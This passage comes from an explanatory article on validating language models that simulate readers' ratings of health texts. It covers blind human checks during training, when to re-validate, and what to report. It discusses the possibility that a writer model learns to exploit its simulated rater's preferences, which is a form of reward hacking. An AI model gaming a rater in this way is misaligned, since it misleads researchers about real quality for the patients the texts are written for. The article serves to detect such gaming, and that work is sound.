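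The system built by Song and colleagues shows no clear sign of having learned to exploit its simulated reader. The average simulated ratings for the two larger writers hardly changed. For the smallest writer, the average for medium-level corrections rose from 0.58 with instructions alone to 0.71 with the full system, a rise of about half a point on the original scale. Human readers might also find these corrections clearer, or the writer might have learned what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. More ratings from GPT-4o-mini cannot show which explanation is right, and the human raters saw only corrections written with instructions alone.

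To settle it, people from the target group need to rate texts from before, during and after training, without knowing which are which. In a similar check described in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models for harmfulness, without seeing the model, the training step or the LLM judge's score. The judge's alpha was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a person, but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so they used it to track changes during training and did not rely on its absolute scores.

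A researcher training a writer of health texts could pause regularly, show target readers pairs of earlier and newer texts, and ask which they prefer. If the simulated ratings keep rising but the readers no longer prefer the newer texts, the researcher should stop training.

### When to validate again

Evidence that simulated ratings agree with people's applies to a particular model, prompt, set of texts and group of readers. When one of these changes, the researcher can often reuse part of the earlier study.

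| Change | What the researcher can reuse | What the researcher needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or settings | Texts and human ratings | Model ratings |
| Type of text, or a newly trained writer | Prompt and rubric | Texts, human ratings and model ratings |
| Language | Study design | Prompt, rubric, texts and both sets of ratings |
| Population | Texts and rubric | Human ratings, and probably the persona and model ratings |

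New model versions are the easiest change to test. They need testing because models differ in which groups they simulate badly, as Ma and colleagues found. A hospital could keep about 100 leaflets with human ratings and have each new version rate them. It should not use this set to improve the prompt. It also should not publish the set, because a later model might learn the ratings from its training data.

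Readers' knowledge may change even if the hospital changes nothing. Many people learned what "mRNA" meant during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ratings of a vaccine leaflet from before then might make it seem harder than it now is.

### What to report

Readers can spot the doubtful date that Ma and colleagues give for Sonnet 4.5, and the separate rubrics that Song and colleagues used, only because both papers describe their methods in detail. A report on a simulated reader should include:

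- the exact model version, settings, persona prompt and rubric, and the number of answers per text
- how the researchers recruited the human raters and measured their health literacy, how many there were at each level, and what instructions they received
- who or what wrote the texts, how the researchers chose them, and how many people rated each one
- a table of paired human and model scores for each literacy level, which shows how often each rater used each score
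- agreement among people and between people and the model, with confidence intervals, the weights or tolerance used, and the method for combining human ratings
- the same results for a prompt with no persona
- for choosing between drafts, the agreement within each topic, the share of ties and the share of the possible gain
- for a replacement test, the allowance for cost and the reason for choosing it
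- for training, who judged the final texts and whether the same model also supplied the reward
- the uses that the researchers tested, and any intended use that they did not test
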